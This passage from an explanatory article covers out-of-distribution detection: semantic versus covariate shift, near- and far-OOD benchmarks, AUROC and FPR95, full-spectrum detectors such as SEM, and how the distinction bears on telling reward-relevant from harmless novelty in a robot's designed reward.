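# Semantic shift and covariate shift as a model for telling reward-relevant novelty from harmless novelty

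## What are semantic shift, covariate shift and a designed reward?

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to recognise inputs unlike the data a model learned from. It developed around image classifiers, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term to 2017 in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Reward design belongs to reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a function that scores an agent's behaviour and the agent learns to score highly. Both subjects deal with situations nobody planned for, some of which matter a good deal while others differ from familiar ones only superficially.

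### Classifiers and their labels

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Statisticians write x for the input and y for the label, and call the features that describe the input its covariates. A training set contains examples with their correct labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, contains 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. Training examples are drawn from the training distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. An input from this distribution is in-distribution (ID), and an input from a different one is out-of-distribution (OOD).

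Most classifiers depend on what the survey calls the closed-world assumption, that every input in use will come from the training distribution. When an input breaks this assumption, the classifier must still choose a label from its fixed list, so a food classifier that receives a selfie will return the name of a food. A high probability for the chosen label doesn't prove that the input was familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

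### Two kinds of shift

Covariate shift, the older of the two terms, comes from statistics. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, was concerned with cases such as sample surveys, where the sample differs in make-up from the whole population. In the standard definition, p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes between training and use, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct labels stay the same, though the classifier may well get them wrong.

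Shimodaira showed that if the statistical model has the right form, the ordinary fitting method remains the best one given enough data, even under covariate shift. If the form is wrong, it is best to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the population than in the sample. Covariate shift therefore does harm through flaws in the model. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) give a one-dimensional example in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, test inputs cluster around −1 and 1, and in both sets the second label is more likely when x is above zero. The test inputs lie closer to the boundary, so misplacing it slightly causes more errors on them than on the training inputs.

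The same paper collects definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another, including one under which p(y|x) changes. Its own definition keeps p(y|x) fixed and applies only where the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud.

Semantic shift is a change that brings in classes absent from the training labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, divides all possible labels into the training labels and everything else. "Mountain" is not a CIFAR-10 label, so a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no correct answer for a photograph of a mountain, and the best it can do is decline to answer. Inputs from new classes are near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they resemble it little. For CIFAR-10, photographs of other single objects, such as bottles and apples, are near-OOD,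 while images of digits or plain textures are far-OOD.

Researchers on detection use the phrase "covariate shift" more loosely. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use it for changes of appearance, such as contrast, lighting or viewpoint. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) applies it wherever the meaning of an image stays constant and other features change, and gives a camera at night as the example. The strict definition differs in two ways. It describes a population of inputs, whereas a detector has to judge one image at a time. Taken literally, it can also cover new classes. The correct label for a photograph of a bicycle was always "bicycle", so if the list of labels is wide enough, a sudden influx of bicycles changes p(x) but not p(y|x). The bicycle counts as a semantic shift only because the training list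 doesn't include it.

In both uses, covariate shift leaves the correct label for each input unchanged. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore covariate-shifted ID, meaning that its class is familiar but its appearance has changed. Zhang and colleagues hold that a classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Yang, Zhou and Liu gave the name full-spectrum detection to the harder version of the task, which requires flagging new classes while accepting inputs like the blurred dog as familiar. Researchers still disagree about which changes count as semantic shift and which as covariate shift.

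### How to score a detector

A detector assigns each input an OOD score and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple score that remains a common baseline. It uses the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely label and treats a low probability as a sign of novelty. The threshold is a separate choice, and a lower one catches more new classes but also raises more false alarms.

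Suppose that a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and that a detector gives ten images these scores:

| Image | Group | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, sharp photograph | ID | 0.05 |
| Dog, sharp photograph | ID | 0.10 |
| Second dog, sharp photograph | ID | 0.20 |
| Second cat, sharp photograph | ID | 0.30 |
| Dog, blurred photograph | Covariate-shifted ID | 0.60 |
| Fox | Near-OOD | 0.35 |
| Wolf | Near-OOD | 0.55 |
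| Bicycle | Far-OOD | 0.70 |
| Mountain | Far-OOD | 0.80 |
| Page of text | Far-OOD | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags four of the five new-class images, misses the fox and wrongly flags the blurred dog. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. The ten images make 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The detector ranks 23 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 92%. It gets two wrong because the fox and the wolf score below the blurred dog. Without the blurred dog, the AUROC would be 100%, so the choice of test images can hide a detector's weakness.

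Measured results vary widely. With their baseline score, Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 95% at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, but only 61% at telling words in blog posts from words in newswire, which is similar in style.

The other common measure, FPR95, does fix a threshold. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positives. Papers differ on which group counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses ID images, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID images. Zhang and colleagues use OOD images, so theirs is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. With five images in each group, 95% means all five. Under the first convention, the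 threshold must be above 0.60 to accept the blurred dog, which also lets in the fox and the wolf, so FPR95 is 40%. Under the second, with the same detector and scores, the threshold drops to 0.35 to catch the fox, and the blurred dog is the only false alarm, so FPR95 is 20%. Lower is better under both conventions, but a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one the paper uses.

Neither number depends on how rare novelty is, but that rarity matters in deployment. If one input in a thousand is truly new, a detector that catches it while also flagging 20% of familiar inputs raises about two hundred false alarms for each correct detection.

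### Rewards, designed and intended

An agent that acts is usually modelled with a Markov decision process rather than a list of labels. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function that gives each state a number, and often a horizon, the number of steps the agent has. The agent looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that earns the largest expected total reward. The framework doesn't specify where the reward function comes from, so somebody has to write it or train it.

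*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a route by a list of features, such as how many steps the robot spends on each kind of ground. The designed reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. In one of the paper's simulations the weights are +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. If a robot has ten steps and stays on the target once it arrives, a route over three cells of dirt earns 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 1 = 7.3, and an equally long route over grass earns 6.4. A two-cell short cut across the grass earns 7.6, so the weights also determine how much grass the robot should cross to arrive sooner.

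Suppose two cells of lava replace the grass on the short cut. The designer never thought of lava, so its weight is zero. The lava route then earns 8.0, more than any other route, and a robot that maximises this total drives into the lava. The result is no better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, where the robot's terrain recogniser has never encountered lava, so its output is meaningless and the reward for that cell is arbitrary.

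The designed reward, which many papers call the proxy, is the function that the designer wrote down. The intended reward is the function that would express what she wants, including what she left unsaid. The two can agree in every situation she tested and differ in one she did not test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat the designed reward as evidence about the intended reward rather than as its definition.

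Most researchers consider a gap between the proxy and the true reward normal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) says that writing a reward by hand that fully captures the designer's objectives is "rarely possible". It describes the usual practice as writing a proxy, training the agent, watching what it does, and editing out the unwanted incentives. This process can remove only the faults that appear while someone is watching. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine how much information the designer would have to provide to close the gap in advance. If she sends the agent a message about her preferences, and the agent builds its proxy from that message, the message needs at least as many bits as the proxy contains about the true reward. They argue that a safe proxy for a very capable agent that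 pursues outcomes would require an impractically long message.

### Four things on the way to the target

A designer plans a delivery robot with only dirt, grass and a target in mind, and the robot then encounters four things she did not think of. As a working definition, novelty is reward-relevant if it changes which behaviour she would want, and harmless otherwise.

| What the robot meets | Does it look new? | What the designer would want | Kind of novelty |
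|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Yes | Keep off | Reward-relevant |
| Dirt darkened by rain, as firm as before | Yes | Drive on | Harmless |
| A pot of gold beside the path | Yes | Stop and collect it, or at least report it | Reward-relevant |
| A bed of rare seedlings that looks like ordinary grass | No | Go round | Reward-relevant |

Errors on these cases differ in severity, which regret measures as the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action available. If the robot avoids three cells of wet dirt by taking a five-cell detour over dry ground, it earns a reward of 5.5 instead of 7.3, so its regret is 1.8, whereas driving into lava may destroy the robot.

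If the designer's three kinds of ground are treated as the training labels, lava is a new class, or a semantic shift, and wet dirt is covariate-shifted in-distribution (ID) data, a familiar class with a changed look. A full-spectrum detector should flag lava and accept wet dirt, which is what the designer would want. Could the split between semantic and covariate shift be used to build such a detector, even though she never said what she thinks of lava or wet dirt?

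A detector should flag the pot of gold as readily as the lava, but the OOD score measures only how unfamiliar each one is, not whether the robot should approach it. A robot that avoids anything unfamiliar will miss the gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. A system that goes by appearance won't flag the seedlings at all, because they look like grass on camera and the designed reward assigns them the usual −0.2 per cell.

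Reinforcement learning has its own versions of the split, but they don't separate reward-relevant novelty from harmless novelty. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues suggests that agents built for a single environment, such as game players, should refuse to act under any change of input. Under that rule, a delivery robot would stop every time it rained. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that a reinforcement learning agent has no ground-truth labels. They distinguish sensory shifts, which alter what the agent observes, from semantic shifts, which alter how the environment behaves, as when a tyre loses some of its grip. Reward appears in neither definition. Rain that made the dirt slightly more slippery would count as a semantic shift even if the designer did not care, while the seedlings would not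 count as a shift because they look like any other grass and affect driving in the same way.

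## How do benchmarks test for new classes while tolerating changed appearance?

In the first OOD detection benchmarks, researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and counted every image from another as OOD, whatever it showed. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of objects might be tested on random noise, house numbers or scenes. These benchmarks did not test whether a detector tolerates changed appearance. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, objected that low-level image statistics are enough to tell such images apart, so a high score need not mean that the detector responds to content. They also pointed out that Tiny ImageNet, one of the datasets treated as OOD, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. A detector is therefore penalised for treating a Tiny ImageNet frog as a known class, even though it is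 one.

### Near and far

Ahmed and Courville wanted detectors to tolerate changes such as camera or compression artefacts and to flag changes in what the object is. They therefore took the new class from the same dataset as the old ones. One of their benchmarks uses photographs of six kinds of spider. The researcher trains a classifier on five of them, tests whether a detector flags the sixth, and repeats this with each kind held out in turn. Because all the photographs come from one collection, its quirks provide few clues about which kind is new. The set-up also resembles a real task, since a tool that identifies species from naturalists' photographs should ask for an expert when it receives a species it wasn't trained on.

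Zhang and colleagues credit Ahmed and Courville with dividing new classes into a hard group and an easy one. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, discussed the division under the names near-OOD and far-OOD. In their example of a system that detects diseases in medical images, patients with unusual combinations of diseases are near-OOD and will come up often, while a completely broken sensor is far-OOD and much rarer.

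Winkens and colleagues also proposed a measure of how near new classes are to old ones, called the confusion log probability. They trained five networks to classify the old and new classes together. For each test image from a new class, they summed the networks' average probabilities for the old classes, then averaged these sums over the images and took the logarithm. With CIFAR-10 as the old classes, leopards score −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, the networks assign about 15% probability to the CIFAR-10 classes, which include cat and dog, for a leopard image and about 0.5% for an oak tree. The measure requires labelled examples of the new classes, so it can grade a benchmark but can't help a detector in use.

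Progress on far-OOD did not carry over to near-OOD. Winkens and colleagues added contrastive training, which teaches a network to distinguish each training image from all the others, and separated CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the softmax score, reached 89.9%. On a near-OOD pair, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the new classes, the contrastive method scored 78.3% and the baseline 77.1%.

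Later benchmarks kept the names near-OOD and far-OOD but did not always sort datasets by resemblance. Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets of new classes for CIFAR-10 by content. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, so they sorted its datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore score low on ImageNet's near-OOD datasets partly because those datasets were labeled near-OOD for being hard to detect.

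### Four groups of test images

Near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) images both show new classes. Researchers did not agree on how tests should treat images of familiar classes in a new style. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a 2020 paper on a detector called Generalized ODIN counted all such images as OOD, while later researchers argued that a model should generalise to them. Many benchmarks left them out.

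In the 2022 paper that introduced full-spectrum detection, Yang and colleagues included test images of known classes with changed appearance and counted them as familiar. They divided the test images into four groups. Their simplest benchmark, DIGITS, uses a classifier trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset.

| Group | Datasets | What the images show | Right response |
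|---|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST | Handwritten digits | Accept |
| Covariate-shifted ID | USPS, SVHN | Digits from the US post; house numbers photographed in the street | Accept |
| Near-OOD | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | Letters; items of clothing | Flag |
| Far-OOD | Texture, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 | Textures, objects, scenes | Flag |

The near-OOD images have plain backgrounds like MNIST's, so a letter from notMNIST looks more like a training image than a photographed house number does. To do well, a detector must accept a colourful photograph of a 7 and flag a white letter on a black background.

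Yang and colleagues built a second benchmark to show that the problem matters in practice. It simulates a system that learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected in one region of Spain. The covariate-shifted ID images are chest X-rays from two other sources, one of them Hannover Medical School, so the disease is the same but the hospital and the machine are different. X-rays of hand bones and CT scans of COVID-19 patients are near-OOD, and digits, textures and everyday photographs are far-OOD. The near-OOD group is easier than what a hospital would face because it contains no chest X-rays that show a different lung disease, which are the difficult case for a doctor.

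### The SEM score

Yang and colleagues also proposed SEM, a detector for the new task. It scores how familiar an image's content is and is meant to ignore the image's style. Unlike the OOD score defined earlier, SEM is higher for more familiar images.

Let x be the features a network computes from an image. Suppose x consists of semantic features x_s, which describe content, and non-semantic features x_n, which describe style. We want log p(x_s), the log-probability of the content under the training distribution. No one knows how to isolate x_s in a trained network, so we have to derive log p(x_s) from quantities we can estimate.

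The derivation starts from the assumption that content and style are independent, which means that

p(x) = p(x_s) · p(x_n).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x_s) + log p(x_n).

Moving the style term to the other side gives the score:

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

Computing the right-hand side requires only the probability of all the features together and the probability of the style. Yang and colleagues estimate the first by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the features from the top of the network, with one cluster for each of the ten digits. They estimate the second from the network's first layer. Each channel of that layer produces a map of responses across the image, and they record each map's mean and standard deviation. These numbers capture properties such as contrast and texture but carry little information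 about which digit is present. They then fit a second mixture, with three clusters, to these numbers.

Invented figures show what the subtraction is meant to do:

| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 7 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| House number 7 | −16 | −10 | −6 |
| Letter A, white on black | −15 | −4 | −11 |

A detector that used log p(x) alone would rank the house number as more novel than the letter. After the subtraction, the two sevens are equally familiar and the letter is more novel than either.

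The sevens match exactly only because the street photograph accounts for six units in both columns. In a real network the two figures come from different layers and different fitted mixtures, so they need not agree. The independence assumption can also fail. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x) always equals p(x_s | x_n) · p(x_n), so without the assumption the subtraction gives log p(x_s | x_n), which measures how usual the content is for that style. If nearly all the polar bears in a training set stand on snow, a polar bear on grass would look novel even though its class is familiar.

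### Scores below 50%

DIGITS was almost solved before Yang and colleagues added the shifted digits. The detectors they compared included the energy score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes into one number, and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | Near-OOD, no shifted ID | Near-OOD, shifted ID added | Far-OOD, shifted ID added |
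|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.06 | 36.12 | 54.93 |
| Energy | 99.49 | 31.56 | 54.20 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.85 | 69.76 | 67.53 |
| SEM | 93.85 | 88.47 | 69.73 |

The near-OOD averages in the first column differ slightly from those calculated from the separate figures Yang and colleagues report for the two datasets. For softmax, the separate figures average 94.1. This difference is tiny compared with the drop in the second column.

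On the test without shifted digits, the style term log p(x_n) alone reached 99.78% on near-OOD and 99.96% on far-OOD, better on average than any of the detectors designed to find new classes. The term is built from contrast and texture, so a detector could score well on this test by being sensitive to style.

The energy score's 31.56% is far worse than guessing. Given a random letter or garment and a random digit, the detector ranks the digit as more novel about two times in three. This can happen because most of the familiar images are shifted digits. The test contains 35,330 of them and 10,000 MNIST digits, so MNIST supplies only 22% of the familiar images. A detector that ranked every new-class image as more novel than every MNIST digit but less novel than every shifted digit would score 22%. If the test pools the images in these proportions, the energy score ranked a random new-class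 image as more novel than a random shifted digit only about 12% of the time.

Reversing the detector's scores would not fix it. The shifted digits would then rank as less novel than the letters, but ordinary MNIST digits would rank as the most novel images of all. Changing the threshold would not help either, because if wet dirt scores as more novel than lava, every threshold that makes the delivery robot stop for lava also makes it stop for wet dirt.

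SEM did much better on near-OOD, but subtracting the style term contributed less to the gain than expected from the derivation. Yang and colleagues reached 87.28% with log p(x) alone, so the subtraction added about one point. On far-OOD, it added about nine points, from 60.80% to 69.73%. The team also fine-tuned the network beforehand, partly on artificially blended images, and without that step SEM scored 83.03% on near-OOD.

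SEM does worse than softmax and energy on the older test. This is probably partly because subtracting log p(x_n) raises the score of any image whose low-level statistics are rare in the training data, including pictures of textures as well as house numbers. On textures, in the test without shifted digits, SEM reached 77.26% and the energy score reached 99.93%.

Results on the other benchmarks varied. On the chest X-rays, with the new hospitals included, softmax scored 21.70% on near-OOD, energy 45.47% and SEM 97.24%. But SEM scored only 52.50% at telling the X-rays from CIFAR-10's everyday photographs, while Mahalanobis scored 77.05%. A third benchmark used CIFAR-10 for training and treated corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes as familiar. There SEM beat softmax on near-OOD by only 75.73% to 71.55%. Yang and colleagues suggest that more complex training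 images make a network focus more on content, which leaves less style for SEM to remove.

### From digits to ImageNet

That comparison used small networks and mostly small images. Zhang and colleagues repeated it in 2023 on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They kept the new-class images the same and added three sets of shifted images to the familiar images. The first contains photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. The second, ImageNet-R, contains renditions of ImageNet classes in other styles, and the third contains newly collected photographs of the same classes.

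On near-OOD, the softmax score fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most of the other methods lost more than ten points. Scores did not collapse as they did on DIGITS, partly because the mix was different, with about 50,000 shifted images added to 45,000 ordinary ones. The two averages imply that softmax scored about 47% on the shifted images alone, slightly worse than guessing.

MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups and then classifies within each group, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. It started below softmax and finished above it, so a ranking from the standard test may not hold when the style changes.

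Changing the training images helped more. AugMix trains a network on blends of several altered copies of each photograph. Combined with a detector called SHE, it reached 69.66% on full-spectrum near-OOD, the best result Zhang and colleagues found, compared with 61.21% for SHE on a normally trained network. Their explanation is that varied training images make a network rely less on features that merely accompany a class. The improvement did not extend to far-OOD, where SHE scored about 83% with or without AugMix.

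### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have raised average scores but have not solved the hardest cases. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives full-spectrum results for more than twenty methods. Its own method, ranked activation shift, sorts the activations in the network's last hidden layer by size. It replaces the largest with the average largest value found on training images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, then computes the energy score as usual. The table compares ranked activation shift with four other methods on ImageNet-1K, again in percent. The last column averages the two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

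| Method | Standard test, all new classes | Full-spectrum, all new classes | Full-spectrum, near-OOD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.55 | 67.71 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 84.03 | 66.67 | 56.6 |
| Ranked activation shift | 86.55 | 70.25 | 57.3 |
| GradNorm | 83.34 | 75.17 | 62.7 |
| ASH | 89.68 | 76.25 | 60.5 |

ASH, which deletes most activations and rescales the rest, has the best full-spectrum average of the listed methods. Its lead comes from the far-OOD datasets. On near-OOD, it does no better than the 2016 softmax baseline, and the best method there, GradNorm, beats that baseline by only two points.

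Results are worse on ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 of the classes. Of the 23 entries that Guglielmo and Masana list, 15 score below 50% on SSB-hard, including energy at 47.56% and ranked activation shift at 47.42%. ImageNet-200 is the easier benchmark on the standard test because it has fewer classes, and Zhang and colleagues measured 83.34% there for softmax on near-OOD. Under full-spectrum conditions, softmax averages 54.4%, compared with 60.8% on ImageNet-1K. The lower score is probably because ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of these 200 classes, at least three times the number of ordinary test photographs. A full-spectrum score therefore depends on the number of shifted images in the benchmark as well as the quality of the detector.

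Another problem is that these benchmarks change the style of familiar classes but take the new classes from other datasets, which have styles of their own, so it is hard to tell whether a detector has picked up the new class or the different style. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai et al., 2025) addresses this by splitting ImageNet itself. It groups closely related classes and makes half of each group familiar and half new, so that a dalmatian is ID and a Great Pyrenees is OOD. Its benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, applies the same split to the corrupted, restyled and newly collected images, so both kinds of dog can appear in every style and style alone no longer shows which classes are new.

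Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Adding changes of style lowered each detector's score by between four and seven points. The best, NegPrompt, fell from 80.95% to 75.14%, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The drops are smaller than those on the earlier full-spectrum benchmarks, but the models are different too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the even-handed split.

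Two further tests used naturally occurring changes. One used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, some in locations absent from the training data, with other species and empty frames as the new classes. The best detector, NegLabel, scored 78.74%, while NegPrompt came last with 57.62%. The other test used satellite images from different years, with other kinds of building or land use as the new classes. All nine detectors scored between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing. The models also classified the familiar satellite images poorly, and none got more than about 41% of them right.

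Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, report much higher numbers, but for a different problem. They corrupt images of familiar and new classes alike because, they reason, a change in weather affects everything in view. Their method, DART, uses softmax scores to split the first batch of incoming images into probably familiar and probably new, then averages the features of each group to get two reference points. It scores each later image by which point is closer, and updates both points as new batches arrive.

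On ImageNet with 15 kinds of severe corruption, DART averaged 89.05%, and the next best method, ODIN, averaged 80.01%. The Mahalanobis score, which uses statistics stored from the training data, averaged 26.25%. Every test image was equally corrupted, so this low score cannot come from comparing corrupted images of familiar classes with clean images of new ones.

DART never has to score a blurred dog as more familiar than a sharp fox, so its 89.05% can't be compared with the 76.25% for ASH. DART's performance also depends on the stream of images it receives. In the main tests, half the images in each batch were new, all from one dataset. When Lee and colleagues mixed five new datasets, the AUROC fell to 68.08%. They report that tracking still works when only one image in a hundred is new, provided that the reference points have settled early.

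Some researchers think detectors should not tolerate changed appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) holds that a detector should flag covariate-shifted images because they can make a network unreliable. The ImageNet results lend this some support. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes fell from 76.18% to 54.35% when shifted images were included, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images alone. A detector that accepts all of them, as full-spectrum detection requires, lets through roughly two wrong labels for every right one. The 2025 paper scores detectors on how well they identify shifted images, so flagging a blurred dog counts as a success there but as a false alarm in a full-spectrum benchmark.

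## Who decides which changes count as semantic?

Each benchmark uses a fixed list of classes that people chose for their own reasons. With a different list, the same photograph could count as familiar instead of new.

### Degrees of novelty

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an image with a new label can still show a known class. The two labels may mean nearly the same thing, like "African bush elephant" and "African elephant". One may include the other, as "food" includes "corn". Or the new label may leave out part of the picture, as when a photograph labelled "athlete" also shows a T-shirt. Classifiers assign high confidence to such images, and the benchmark counts that as a mistake.

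Long and colleagues argue that no exact amount of difference from the training data makes an image OOD. They compare this to the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet after enough grains no heap is left. Other researchers have removed the doubtful images by hand, but this is slow and depends on the judgement of whoever does it. Long and colleagues instead measure how far each image has shifted in meaning and, separately, in appearance.

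Their measure uses CLIP, which represents images and captions as lists of numbers in a shared space. They multiply each list by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates it without losing information, and treat the first half of the result as semantic and the second half as covariate. They learn the matrix from captions because captions are easy to edit. Each training step compares three, such as "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a lamp". The two dog captions should end up closer together than the two photo captions in the semantic half, and the reverse should hold in the covariate half. They then use the same matrix to split images.

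The semantic shift of a test image x is its distance to the nearest training image:

D_sem(x) = min over training images z of dist(x_sem, z_sem).

Covariate shift uses the other half of the list. In practice, Long and colleagues use the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. They checked the split by classifying ImageNet-1K photographs with each half alone. Accuracy was 67.49% with the semantic half and 7.31% with the covariate half, compared with 70.11% with the full list. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains some information about the class.

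Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than ImageNet-1K, into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift. They also generated 320,000 images in 51 styles, including watercolour and papercut, because ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style. Each test mixed one group of images, all counted as new, with ImageNet-1K test images. The table shows how many points of AUROC a detector gained or lost, on average, with each extra level of shift. KNN measures how far an image is from the nearest training images in the classifier's features.

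| Detector | Real images, per semantic level | Real images, per covariate level | Generated images, per semantic level | Generated images, per covariate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

On real images, softmax gained about 39 points between the lowest and highest semantic levels. Changes of appearance had a smaller effect and made new classes harder to flag, probably because an unusual style disturbs the features that carry the content. On generated images, changes of appearance made new classes easier to flag for five of the eight detectors tested. Long and colleagues suggest that a strong enough style looks novel in itself. For the Mahalanobis score, a step in style improved detection more than a step in meaning. The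 generated images may exaggerate how well detectors do, since image generators leave traces that detectors can pick up.

The two kinds of shift tend to occur together in real photographs. Of the 43,793 images at the highest covariate level, 38,703 were also at the highest semantic level, and none were at the lowest.

The graded benchmark still needs a boundary, because AUROC requires two groups. The benchmark counts even the images at the lowest semantic level as new. Softmax scored 68.0% on the whole of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the groups with larger semantic shifts, so the choice of which images to count changed the score by 11.5 points.

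The measure also depends on two lists of words, one for content and one for appearance. Long and colleagues took the content words from the labels of ImageNet-21K, which include "beach" and "snow". Other datasets treat both as background. Moving a dog from a lawn to a snowfield is a covariate shift if snow counts as background, but at least partly a semantic shift if it counts as content. Long and colleagues count only style, image alterations and lighting as covariate, and invite other researchers to change the list to suit their needs.

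### The training labels set the semantic space

*Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from the same group, derives the split from the classifier's training classes instead of a list of words. It begins with two classifiers. One learns collie, husky and chihuahua as separate classes, while the other learns a single class, "dog", alongside other objects. A beagle is clearly a new class for the first classifier, but the usual definition gives no clear answer for the second.

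Suppose there are k training classes, and let μ_i be the average feature vector of class i. The semantic space S contains every direction in which these averages differ:

S = span{μ_1 − μ_2, μ_2 − μ_3, …, μ_(k−1) − μ_k}.

The span is the set of all combinations of these differences. The covariate space contains the remaining directions, along which all the class averages are equal.

The delivery robot shows how this works. Suppose it measures the greenness and temperature of the ground, and its classifier knows only dirt and grass:

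| Ground | Greenness | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.1 | 15 |
| Grass | 0.9 | 15 |
| Lava under a dark crust | 0.1 | 700 |

The difference between the dirt and grass averages is (0.1 − 0.9, 15 − 15) = (−0.8, 0), so the semantic space is greenness alone, and temperature is covariate. Lava has the same greenness as dirt, so the two coincide in the semantic space. If the designer adds a third class, sunlit rock, at (0.1, 40), the difference between dirt and rock is (0, −25), which brings temperature into the semantic space. Lava is then far from dirt in that space, even though its own features have not changed.

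Long and colleagues prove that a post-hoc detector, which works from an already trained classifier without changing it, cannot separate two groups that differ only in the covariate space if it relies on the classifier's outputs. Their proof assumes a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the totals into probabilities. A feature with the same average in every class does nothing to tell the classes apart, so training drives its weights to zero. The classifier then produces the same distribution of outputs for both groups. They call a test on such groups intractable, and propose that benchmarks use only new classes that lie at least a set distance from every known class within the semantic space.

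That condition makes detection possible but does not ensure it. A linear classifier becomes more confident as an input moves away from the boundary between classes. With sunlit rock on the list, the classifier would label lava at 700 °C as rock with near certainty, and a detector based on the softmax score would not flag it.

The proof also assumes that every class has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, so Long and colleagues tested the result in two settings. In a simulation with four features, the known classes had different averages only in the first two. When a new class matched a known one in those two features, three detectors scored between 50.6% and 51.8%, however much it differed in the other two. When the new class lay halfway between two known ones in the semantic space, the detectors scored between 73.4% and 79.7%.

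The other test used 126 classes of dog from ImageNet. Long and colleagues trained one network on 100 of these breeds as separate classes. For a second network, they merged the same 100 breeds into one class, "dog", and added 99 non-dog classes. They then tested how well ten detectors could distinguish photographs of the 100 known breeds from photographs of the other 26. They also tested the second network on 20 new non-dog classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

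| Detector | New breeds, network trained on breeds | New breeds, network trained on "dog" | New non-dog classes, network trained on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.2 | 50.8 | 82.4 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 51.5 | 81.5 |
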